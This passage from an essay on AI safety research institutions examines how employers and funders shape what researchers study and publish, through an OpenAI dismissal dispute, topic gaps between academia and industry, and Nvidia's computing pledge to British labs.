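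A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If so, readers of the company's publications would get too favourable an impression of AI even if every paper were accurate. The accounts of one or two former employees cannot establish how common this was, and a company has legitimate reasons to check papers for trade secrets or dangerous details. CSER itself had recommended more caution about publishing.

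In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the related question of what safety researchers may tell outsiders. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

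The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator do its work. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. In either case, OpenAI had more control over the research than any donor to a university centre, because it employed the researchers, owned the models they studied and wrote the rules on what they could disclose. A foundation that disliked an Oxford philosopher's paper could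 decline to renew a grant, but it would not normally own the evidence the philosopher used.

Nonprofits fall between universities and AI companies. Their managers can hold back a report, and a nonprofit that tests a company's unreleased models may have to accept the company's terms to get access. Such an evaluator can therefore be financially independent of the company but still need its cooperation.

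### Do the settings produce different topics?

The best available comparison, by Strauss and colleagues, suggests that universities and AI companies reward different research, since the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing and left ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. The researchers also found large gaps in both groups' published research on AI in use, for example in healthcare and finance, and recommended giving outsiders more access to data about deployed systems. University researchers may have neglected some of these subjects because the companies had the data.

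Published papers are an imperfect guide to what company researchers study, because the company decides which papers to release. Suppose a company's staff write 60 papers on alignment and 40 on bias, and internal reviewers approve 90% of the alignment papers and 50% of the bias papers. The company then publishes 54 papers on alignment and 20 on bias, so bias accounts for 40% of the papers written but only 27% of those published. Nobody has published the figures needed to correct for this.

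The comparison also cannot separate an employer's influence from differences in who chooses to work there. People who care about discrimination may avoid AI companies, and people who want to test the newest models may join them. Researchers who change employers can help distinguish the two. The governance team at FHI kept much the same research agenda when it became a nonprofit, and Murfet left his university post to pursue a subject he had already chosen. In both cases, the move changed the speed and scale of the work more than its topic.

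Topics can also spread from companies and nonprofits to universities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how an AI model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Supporters of the approach would say that it became popular because it was producing results.

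Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in 2024 for why academic specialists in language had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke describes the field's growth fairly well. Professors changed subject because students arrived wanting to work on the topic and money was available for it. Companies can leave a topic faster than universities, where a student halfway through a thesis cannot easily switch. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer.

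The employer's influence on research is clearest when the employer controls something that other kinds of institution lack, such as data from a product in use or large amounts of computing power. When the work needs only a good idea and time to think, the employer affects the form of the research more than the question it addresses.

### Nvidia's gift of computing power

Universities may soon have more computing power for safety research, though much of it will come from a company. In October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, pledged computing power worth an estimated US$250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the pledge included no cash. Nvidia had yet to agree on the suppliers, the technical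 design or the commercial terms.

Headlines also made the named recipients' share look larger than it was. According to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), most of the computing is for the wider British research community, with only a portion going to BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London. Imperial's portion is to cover safety engineering and robotics. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, reported that a week later the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit.

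The gift could give university researchers computing power on a scale that philanthropists have rarely offered. A team that could previously test a safeguard on one small model might test it on many larger ones. The gift would not give researchers access to closed models, because developers would still have to agree to share them.

Nvidia's gift of computing leaves researchers less choice than cash would. Dina points out that Nvidia is paying for computing that its partners sell and that runs on its chips. The planned research also uses Nvidia's software for running and securing agents. In *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026), Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, warned that researchers who mainly use one company's tools may produce safety tests that reflect those tools. He wanted the government to insist on open publication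 and to connect the work to national plans for evaluating AI.

A safety test could reflect a supplier's interests without anyone intending it. If researchers build a test around the permissions and alarms in Nvidia's software, a system that uses that software will be easier to test and may score better. A rival that protects users in another way might need a different test. Other researchers could later adopt the Nvidia-based test as a standard only because it was available first.

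The gift is also in tension with the two labs' purpose. UKRI wanted their work to reduce Britain's dependence on large technology providers, and neither lab's main subject was agent safety. Free computing for agent safety gives their staff a reason to spend more time on it, much as grants for insurance or biosecurity gave FHI staff a reason to work on those subjects. The free computing may also reduce the pressure to find methods that need less of it.

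Dependence on Nvidia predates this pledge. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, already used Nvidia chips. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab Festival launches* lists both Nvidia and its competitor AMD among BOLD's collaborators, and the festival took place before the October announcement. A lab with a second supplier and public money for salaries can more easily refuse unwelcome terms than one that relies on Nvidia for everything.

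Most of that public money depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI initially promised each lab about £8 million, and these sums combined are roughly a quarter of the possible total for the labs. If the labs hire fellows for projects that need Nvidia's chips, they could struggle to do without the company when the five years end.

Donated computing power also favours some disciplines over others. A director can use an unrestricted grant to appoint a historian, a lawyer or a philosopher, but free use of Nvidia's chips mainly helps people who run experiments on AI systems. A pledge of computing power could therefore increase their share of AI futures research even if the company never expressed a view on what they should study.
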